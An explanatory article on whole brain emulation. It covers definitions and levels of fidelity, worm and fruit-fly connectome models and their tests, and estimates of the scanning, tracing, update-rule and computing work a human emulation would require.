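# Whole brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence

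## What counts as emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation, informally called mind uploading, is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original did, and for the same reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the idea its standard form. They divided the required capabilities into scanning, interpretation and running. In the version they thought most feasible, technicians preserve a brain after death, cut it into thin slices and image every slice. Software then traces the cells through the images and estimates the numbers the model needs. A computer runs the model, which is connected to a simulated or robotic body.

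A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and change how groups of neurons respond. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. It shows them at a single moment, but synapses strengthen and weaken, and over days and months some vanish and new ones grow. Plasticity is the general name for the changes by which a brain learns and remembers.

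The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is about the simplest model that produces spikes. It has one variable, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving from synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, and V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to when no current arrives. The time constant τ, often ten or twenty milliseconds, sets how fast charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, V drops to a reset value, and every downstream neuron receives an input proportional to the strength of the connecting synapse. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but the synaptic strengths, thresholds and time constants must be measured separately or guessed. The equation doesn't include plasticity, so the network can't learn unless the modeller adds a rule for changing the synaptic strengths. Rules like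 these, which determine how each neuron and synapse changes state from one moment to the next, are the update rules.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. An emulation matches a system's outward results by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of description, while a simulation need only match the results. For example, an emulator of an old computer reproduces what the processor does to the bits in memory, but not the currents in its transistors.

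They made this exact in a footnote. Let a brain have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and that yields outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F equals the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling is allowed because a computer stores a voltage as a binary number. The condition on F rules out a model whose internal states diverge from the brain's but whose G still produces the right outputs.

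Even the weaker condition is too demanding if read strictly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies have nothing in common, and a network of three neurons can already be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains are full of noise and still produce meaningful states. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then behaves as the original might have, though not exactly as it did. For example, an emulated person might order tea on a day when the original orders coffee. This seems the right fix, but it makes success harder to check, because a single divergence between model and animal no longer proves the model wrong. Testers have to compare ranges of behaviour over many trials.

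Seventeen years later, a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), kept the distinction and illustrated it with a hypothetical large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the diarist's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the stored memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. The example slightly overstates the contrast, because people also make up memories, and a faithful emulation of such a person would make up similar ones. Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, has applied the distinction to language models in general. Quoted in the Allen Institute's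 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* in May 2026, he called them "brain simulators" in a sense, since they replicate some human behaviour on a different architecture.

### Levels of success and levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sort attempts at brain emulation into levels by how much they get right. The lowest levels are a parts list of the brain's components (1a), a complete scan (1b), and a database that combines the two (2), none of which is yet an emulation. Level 3, a functional brain emulation, produces basic activity typical of the species, such as a recognisable state of deep sleep. Level 4 adds the full range of the species' behaviour and its capacity to learn. At level 5, the model resembles one individual brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. The owner of an emulated pet, for example, should be able to recognise it as their own.

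Level 6 has three branches: the emulation can fill a social role such as an ordinary job (6a), has conscious experience of the kind the original would have had (6b), or counts as the same person or a surviving continuation (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom set all three aside as poorly understood and concentrated on levels 1 to 5. For machine intelligence, 6a matters most. It is also the one that a mere simulation might reach, because it depends on what the system can do. In the most demanding case, acquaintances cannot tell the emulation's answers from the person's, and a good enough diary model might pass that test too.

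At a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced a separate scale that grades how finely the model represents the brain.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, with no neurons |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, with the links typical of the species |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
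| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels (pores in the membrane), currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these assemblies sit inside the cell |
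| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Integrate-and-fire models sit at level 4. Levels further down the table require less theory and more computing power. Basic mechanics is well understood, but there are a great many molecules to simulate, whereas a brain region is one object with an exceedingly complicated function. Any claim to have emulated something must also state the level, since a model can reproduce the causes at level 4 and miss those at level 6.

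An informal poll at the workshop put the requirement at levels 4 to 6, with a scan at a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres. The thinnest axons are at most about 50 nanometres across, so a coarser image would lose them. Two participants hoped that higher-level models would do, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals inside the cell contribute would probably require level 6 or deeper. The roadmap's choice of what to scan and compute rests on these hunches from a small group who had come to discuss how to build an emulation. Nobody had an experiment that could settle the matter.

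### What would have to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions behind their proposal so that experiments could refute it. One is computability, meaning that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can compute whatever the brain does that affects behaviour. A clear example of a mental ability beyond any Turing machine would refute this assumption, and a long run of failed emulations that nobody could otherwise explain would be weaker evidence against it. Digital computers can represent the brain's continuous signals precisely enough to answer the common objection that brains are analogue. Storing a continuous signal in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, about 6 decibels per bit, so a modest number of bits makes the rounding error smaller than the noise of the synapses themselves.

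Emulation depends more on scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail a summary can replace the brain's small-scale events without changing its behaviour. The assumption holds for lasers, where physicists can predict the growth and decay of the light without following each atom, but fails for turbulent fluids, where the model has to include the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains had no usable cut-off. They propose testing this by modelling a small circuit at several resolutions and comparing each version with the living tissue. By 2008, experimenters had already found that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. This does not rule out a cut-off at the level of synapses, but it makes one at the level of group averages less likely. I expect any refutation to come gradually, because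 after each failure a believer can propose a more demanding model that goes one level deeper.

Scientists must also understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Sebastian Seung points out that every neuron has its own configuration of ion channels. If neurons were infinitely diverse, measuring one would reveal nothing about the next. Seung hopes that neurons of the same type behave alike. Evidence that they don't would undermine this hope, because scientists could not use a sample of a type to predict how the rest behave.

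Emulation also assumes that people can build a computer able to run the model, which would be false if the necessary level of detail turned out to be very deep. A second assumption is that the brain plus a few parts of the body are enough to produce accurate behaviour. Learning in the spinal cord is some evidence against a strict version of this assumption, but the cord has only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so including it would add little to the model. None of these assumptions requires a theory of consciousness, and Sandberg and Bostrom think everything up to level 6a is free of strong metaphysical commitments.

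### Copying without understanding

The remaining assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call non-organicism, is the one that drew in people interested in AI. It holds that building the model requires knowing the component parts and their interactions, but not a total understanding of the brain. They separate knowing how a piece of cortex is wired and how it responds from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose that rhythmic oscillations help the brain bind features into a single concept, and that the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons. A correct model of the neurons will then oscillate even if the modeller has never heard of the theory.

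If that is right, engineers could build machine intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described the result as software intelligence obtained by copying biological intelligence. In 2008 this approach looked very different from building AI from scratch, in which engineers design and train a system without copying a brain. AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from their goal, while emulation had a defined target and seemed reachable by extending existing technology. The contrast is weaker now because engineers train language models without a theory of intelligence too, and Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, judges that these models have surpassed people in many cognitive tasks.

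Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation requires some understanding of the brain. Modellers need the update rules, enough theory to recognise which data matter, and enough grasp of higher-level brain function to test whether a model works. The chemistry alone is a large job, because each neurotransmitter and neuromodulator requires a quantitative model of its effects. In 2008 researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would also need some not yet discovered.

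Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that emulation looks feasible if a wiring diagram is enough, but much less so if neurochemistry or other fine detail matters too. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the connectome is the mind. It applies less to the 2008 proposal, which already called for electrophysiology and probably chemistry as well. It still raises doubt about how much work emulation would take, because each added layer of detail requires researchers to work out more update rules. Non-organicism is hard to refute. The evidence against it would be a model that failed to behave like a brain even though every part had been verified, and in practice researchers couldn't tell that model from one with a missing part.

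### The minimum in 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for their working threshold for classifying existing models of small brains. Their survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five conditions. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent the diversity of cell types, simulate neurons in at least as much detail as point-neuron models (such as integrate-and-fire, which treat the whole cell as a single point), and run at the timescale of spikes.

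The definition of "whole brain" in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* has changed. The text dated September 2025 requires 90% of the neurons. The current definition, given on the website and in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the January 2026 post announcing the finished version, requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model of a human brain could meet both percentages and still leave out the hippocampus, which takes up less than 1% of the brain and without which people form almost no lasting memories of new events.

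The five conditions don't include plasticity or neuromodulators, so a minimal emulation may be unable to learn, in which case it would not reach level 4 of the 2008 ladder. Schons's own working definition is much stricter. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, neurons modelled in several compartments, non-neural cells and a virtual body.

A model could satisfy all five minimum conditions even if its synaptic strengths were badly wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the living brain, as a separate quantity. They want tests that compare a model with the animal on neural activity, on behaviour in a body, and on the response when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off. The field has not yet agreed on a standard for such tests.

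## What simulated worms and flies have shown

Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, even though White and colleagues published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986. They combined images from five worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The lack of a faithful emulation forty years later suggests that a wiring diagram does not determine most of an animal's behaviour.

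### The worm

OpenWorm, an international open-science project, began in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues wrote in *OpenWorm* (2014) that it aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A later overview, *OpenWorm* (2018), describes how the team built Sibernetic, which simulates a soft body in fluid or gel, and c302, which simulates the neurons, and connected the two. The simulated worm could crawl, but signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so it couldn't respond to anything it touched. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the team had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer the rest from other species.

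In 2024 Zhao and colleagues linked a simulated worm's brain and body in BAAIWorm, so that each affects the other. The model has 96 muscles, 14 types of ion channel and 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments. The team checked five of the model neurons against recordings from living cells, then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. It moved forward less well when the team deleted the synapses or gap junctions, so the network contributes to the crawling.

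BAAIWorm leaves out more than half the worm's neurons and all of its behavior except this one kind of movement. Unlike real worms, it doesn't learn which smells go with food and which with harm. It also doesn't represent any particular worm, because its data come from many animals. Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

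Davy Deng, who works on digital brains at MIT, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The worm's history is only indirect evidence for this, because for most of those forty years researchers also lacked good tools for recording from worms. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested it directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a spot of purple light and glow when active. They then stimulated one neuron at a time in 113 worms and watched the other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

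Only 6% of the pairs passed the team's strict test for a reliable response, and many pairs joined by a direct synapse failed it. The team also used a simulation based on the connectome to predict the responses to the same stimulations. A perfect match with the measured responses would have scored 1, but the simulation scored below 0, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. The match improved when the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their own measurements, but it was still poor.

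Part of the missing information is chemical. Neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with, sometimes in under a second. In mutant worms that can't release them normally, signalling matched the wiring better, though still not well. The experiment is limited because the worms could not move and glowing proteins measure voltage slowly and indirectly. The worm is also unusual in that most of its neurons don't fire spikes and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses, so wiring might be a better guide in other animals.

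### Running the fly's wiring diagram

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a far larger brain, and many of its neurons spike. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a running model with very little extra information. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with the same threshold and time constants. When neuron j fires, it changes the input to neuron i by

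w = 0.275 mV × (number of synapses from j to i) × s

where s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Software guesses the sign from the look of the synapses in the microscope images. The 0.275 millivolts is the only number that the team tuned, and the other constants come from earlier work on flies. Every model neuron is silent until the researchers stimulate something.

The team first tested feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in 1 run out of 100. So the result depends on how strongly particular neurons connect, not just on the overall mix of strengths.

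The team then tested the model on living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron, they bred flies in which they could activate that type with light (optogenetics), and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted not to move it, 4 did. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis. Across all 164 testable predictions, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this screen.

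Some of the individual predictions are more impressive. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and living flies behaved the same way. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to a key cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would excite the cell strongly, and imaging confirmed this. Nobody could have predicted this from the two synapse counts alone, because it depends on the rest of the network.

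The model's errors have fairly clear causes. It missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, whereas every neuron in the model starts out silent. It also missed Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves out learning, hunger, thirst and gap junctions. Because all its neurons are identical, it fails the cell-type condition that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal emulation. It is still the best evidence so far that wiring can explain much of behavior, at least for short reflexes that run from a sense organ to a muscle.

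Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system, with the connections fixed by the connectome. They trained the unknown properties of the cells until the network could detect motion in videos. The activity of its neurons then resembled recordings from real flies. The wiring and the task together were enough to predict activity inside the circuit, which is harder than getting the right output. But the method requires researchers to know what a circuit does, which they don't yet know for most of the brain.

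### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 brain model and co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, is Eon's head of engineering. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the demonstration runs in a loop:

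1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The 2024 brain model computes the response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that Eon picked by hand. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, sets the forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
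4. Controllers turn these signals into movements of NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. Training had already fitted the controllers to imitate real flies. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and this changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore never computes how to take a step. In a real fly, much of that computation happens in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model leaves out. Critics objected that a few lines of code could replace the connectome and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. I think they are right about the video. But the objection doesn't apply to the 2024 tests of the brain model, which involved no trained body.

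Eon had conceded most of this in its write-up. It called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because that activity barely affects what the fly does, and said its staff had set some of the links between neurons and movements somewhat arbitrarily. It also pointed out that flies have over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. It added that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

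Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in levels. That idea is reasonable, since Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder has levels too. But if a partly connectome-based model of a few reflexes counts as a partial upload, then the 2024 model already was one. Eon added a body, which could walk without the model.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the critics' point with an experiment. They attached the worm's connectome, with its 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons, to a virtual fly. The fly's 148 body sensors fed the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team left the worm network fixed and trained only the translator, using deep reinforcement learning,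 a trial-and-error method that here rewarded matching the leg movements of real flies.

The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that realistic behaviour is possible without realistic biology. Their method differed from Eon's, though. Eon chose its output neurons by hand and used ready-made controllers, whereas Brunton's team trained a translator from scratch.

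*The digital sphinx* also argues, without testing it, that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's. In eLife's public reviews, one reviewer asked the team to run the experiment with a random network or a shuffled connectome, and the preprint has not yet been revised. Two reviewers also doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk in a rhythm, so the translator may have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. It might have failed at a harder task, such as navigating by sight. One of the two asked how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly connectome and connected it to the body correctly.

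Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, did run this kind of control, with a different model. They used the fly connectome as the fixed core of a trained controller and compared it with a rewired version in which each neuron kept its number of connections, a fully random network, and an ordinary artificial neural network with no connectome. All four received the same training. The table gives the average directional error of each in degrees.

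| Network | Walking straight at 3 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 11.3 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best, and the random network couldn't make sharp turns. The comparison networks lacked the connectome's synapse counts, but the fly network still did best when the team removed its counts too. So "equally well" looks wrong, at least for the fly's own wiring and a demanding task. Even so, the rewired network's error when walking straight was only about two degrees larger than the real network's. But in Shiu's untrained model, shuffling eliminated the feeding response in 99 of 100 runs. Walking and feeding are different behaviours, but the results probably differ because training can make up for bad wiring. Good behaviour from a heavily trained model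 is therefore weak evidence that its wiring is right.

### New maps, games and muscles

Eon's model had no nerve cord partly because FlyWire's map stops at the brain. Two maps published in 2026 each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. Bates, Phelps and colleagues mapped a female with about 160,000 neurons in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026). They found that the strongest influences on motor neurons usually come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, with the brain supervising these local loops. If so, a model with only a brain leaves out much of what controls the legs. In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, released the map of a male, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) called the largest brain map to date.

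Only 18% of the detected synapses in the female map have an identified neuron on both sides, so "complete" needs qualifying. The proportions between cell types agree well with earlier maps, which suggests that the gaps are not badly skewed. Bates and colleagues warn that the influence scores they calculate from the wiring can't replace experiments.

Hobbyists soon used the male connectome to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model was trained on a single song, made little use of visual input and couldn't play other songs. In other projects, a flexible trained network on top of the connectome produced the behavior. One hobbyist project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), includes some feedback.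 Its 166,700 model neurons, with Shiu's settings, drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors send signals back to the simulated fly's sense of balance. The model runs faster than real time on one home graphics card, so computing power no longer limits simple fly models.

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the fly's nerve cord and stimulated its descending neurons in turn. The neuron that drove rhythmic leg activity most strongly was already known to command walking. By pruning the network, they narrowed the source of the rhythm to three interneurons. The rhythm came from the nerve cord's own circuits rather than from a ready-made walking controller.

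At a neuroscience meeting in Washington in November 2026, Janelia researchers showed a model that connects the nerve cord to the body in more detail. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their corresponding neurons, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). When they cued the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active much as they do in live flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This goes beyond Eon's demonstration because the model's internal activity, as well as its movement, resembles the animal's. But it is still a machine-learning model, and outside researchers were waiting for its release at the time of the meeting.

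### Telling an emulation from a look-alike

A model trained to imitate an animal can walk as well as an emulation, so a useful test has to look beyond the trained behaviour. The easiest test, which the eLife reviewer requested, is to replace the connectome with a scrambled one, retrain the model, and see whether performance falls. A fall would show that the original wiring helps, though the model may still work quite differently from the animal, while no fall would show that the performance didn't depend on that wiring.

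A stronger test, which Zanichelli and colleagues propose, is to switch the same neurons on or off in the animal and the model, without refitting the model to the result. The digital sphinx can't be tested this way as a model of a fly, because none of its neurons corresponds to a fly neuron. Shiu's model passed many such tests for feeding. For the worm, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) includes simulations of stimulating core neurons one at a time, for comparison with the responses that Randi's team measured.

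Researchers can also learn about a model by testing it in new situations. A second song was enough to reveal the problem with the Beat Saber fly. With a walking model, researchers could remove a virtual leg and compare the new gait with that of real flies that have lost a leg, as long as the model's training hadn't included leg loss or similar injuries.

Testing whether a model captures an individual fly would take a different experiment. Researchers could train one fly to avoid an odour, map its brain, and check whether the resulting model avoids the odour while a model of an untrained fly does not. This would test whether a scan can recover a memory, which researchers have not attempted with any of the models so far. It would also require much better data, because datasets that combine wiring and recorded activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and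 colleagues.

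## What a human emulation would take, and when it is expected

A human emulation needs a scan of the whole brain, update rules for its neurons and synapses, and a computer large enough to run the model. Once researchers choose a level of detail, they can roughly estimate the size of the scan and the computer, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for the update rules.

### Scanning

By late 2025, the largest pieces of mouse and human brain that researchers had mapped down to the synapse were about one cubic millimetre each. The mouse sample, from the visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses and makes up 0.2% of the brain. The human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses and makes up slightly less than a millionth of the brain. Software did most of the tracing in both, and people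 had checked about 2% of the mouse neurons and about 100 of the human ones.

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 parts and record up to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in sustained use. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres per voxel, that gives

5×10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2×10⁸ voxels per second) = 2.5×10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.

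Zanichelli and colleagues therefore calculate that twenty microscopes would take four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

This figure is probably too low, because it assumes the top sustained speed and no lost time. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, which is 300,000 microscope-years. Scaling up from a current project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain gives 500,000 microscope-years or more. Even the lowest of these estimates would require 19,000 microscopes for a ten-year scan. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion, not including maintenance.

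Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which moves the synapses far enough apart for a light microscope to resolve them. A method called LICONN swells tissue about 16-fold in each direction and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. LICONN used an ordinary laboratory microscope, and a faster design called ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as quickly, though at far too coarse a resolution to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution, but it would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. If each one cost $250,000, the top price of an ExA-SPIM, 16,000 of them would cost about $4 billion and finish in a year.

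Expansion also lets researchers attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, whereas electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. But Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold in each direction would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

### Tracing the neurons

Software must then follow each neuron through the images, and even a low error rate leads to many mistakes. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes a mistake in 0.001% of slices, it makes one mistake every two millimetres on average, and many human axons run for centimetres. A mistake can cut a neuron in two or join it to a neighbour, so people have to check the results.

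In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. AI is quickly reducing this work. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, which generates many ways to join the fragments of a neuron and uses a second model to select those with a plausible shape. It made checking 84 times faster on high-quality images of mouse brain. The same gain on human tissue would still leave nearly two million person-years of work, so a human connectome needs software that makes almost no mistakes.

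The biotech group E11 Bio is trying to avoid most of the checking that automatic tracing of neurons requires. It gives neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, which act as barcodes, so that software can match two pieces of a cell even when the tissue between them is missing. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. The barcodes have to enter the neurons before death, usually inside a virus, and no current virus reaches nearly all the cells in a brain.

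The cost of mapping a neuron, from slicing to checking, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for a young zebrafish. A mouse neuron still costs about $1,000 because it is larger and more branched. Schons thinks a mouse connectome could eventually cost less than $50 million, or under a dollar per neuron, if checking becomes almost unnecessary. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, or $8.6 billion at ten cents, which is similar to the cost of the Human Genome Project.

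### Update rules

A scan shows the brain at the moment of preservation. It can show that a synapse is large, and in mouse cortex larger synapses are reliably stronger. But it can't show how much that synapse would have strengthened after an hour of practice, or whether it would have disappeared the following week. Imaging destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse again.

Models of learning do exist. A common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the delay Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

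Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first (Δt > 0)
Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first (Δt < 0)

The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ, typically tens of milliseconds, sets how close together the spikes must be. The rule fits some laboratory experiments, but it fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies. It also omits sleep, stress and hormones, which affect what people remember.

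Most large brain models leave out long-term learning. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two kinds of human emulation, and neither could form new memories. Such an emulation might hold a conversation for a few minutes but would not remember it the next day.

An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could pass a short test and then gradually become a different person, or stop working sensibly. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people forming new memories while they still talk and act almost normally. This suggests that small chemical changes can affect learning much more than moment-to-moment behaviour.

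To find the rules, researchers need many examples that pair a neuron's type, starting state and inputs with its state minutes, hours or days later. They could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then preserve and image them at different times, though each sample would give only one end point. Nobody knows how many samples would be enough. At $50 to $100 each, a million would cost $50 million to $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a working brain.

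Recording from living brains would avoid that problem, but researchers have recorded only 1 to 2% of a mouse's neurons at once. Schons expects recordings of whole mouse brains late this century, if ever. He instead proposes recording small blocks of brain in many animals, scanning the same blocks, and training AI to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. He calls the idea unproven. Under his plan, researchers would record each block for about ten hours, which could help set the fast properties of neurons but would miss changes that take days or weeks.

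If researchers find the rules that neurons follow, they may not have to repeat most of the work for each person. The rules are probably similar across people, and much of the difference between people may lie in how their neurons are wired.

### Computing

The more detailed of the two cases that Zanichelli and colleagues consider divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels. Its synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. A synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step and a neuron about 345, so one second of brain activity takes:

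- Synapses: 1.7×10¹⁴ × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4×10¹⁹ operations
- Neurons: 8.6×10¹⁰ × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3×10¹⁷ operations

The synapses account for 98% of the work. The count of 170 trillion is near the low end of published estimates, which range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 6.7×10¹³ ordinary operations a second, so the emulation would need about 200,000 of them to run in real time. The H100 is much faster at multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, which is most of what language models do, but that speed doesn't help with a brain's sparse, irregular connections. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that xAI's Colossus cluster, which began with 100,000 H100s, could run a human emulation, but they used the chip's speed for dense grids. At the ordinary speed, 100,000 H100s would provide only half the computing power needed for real time.

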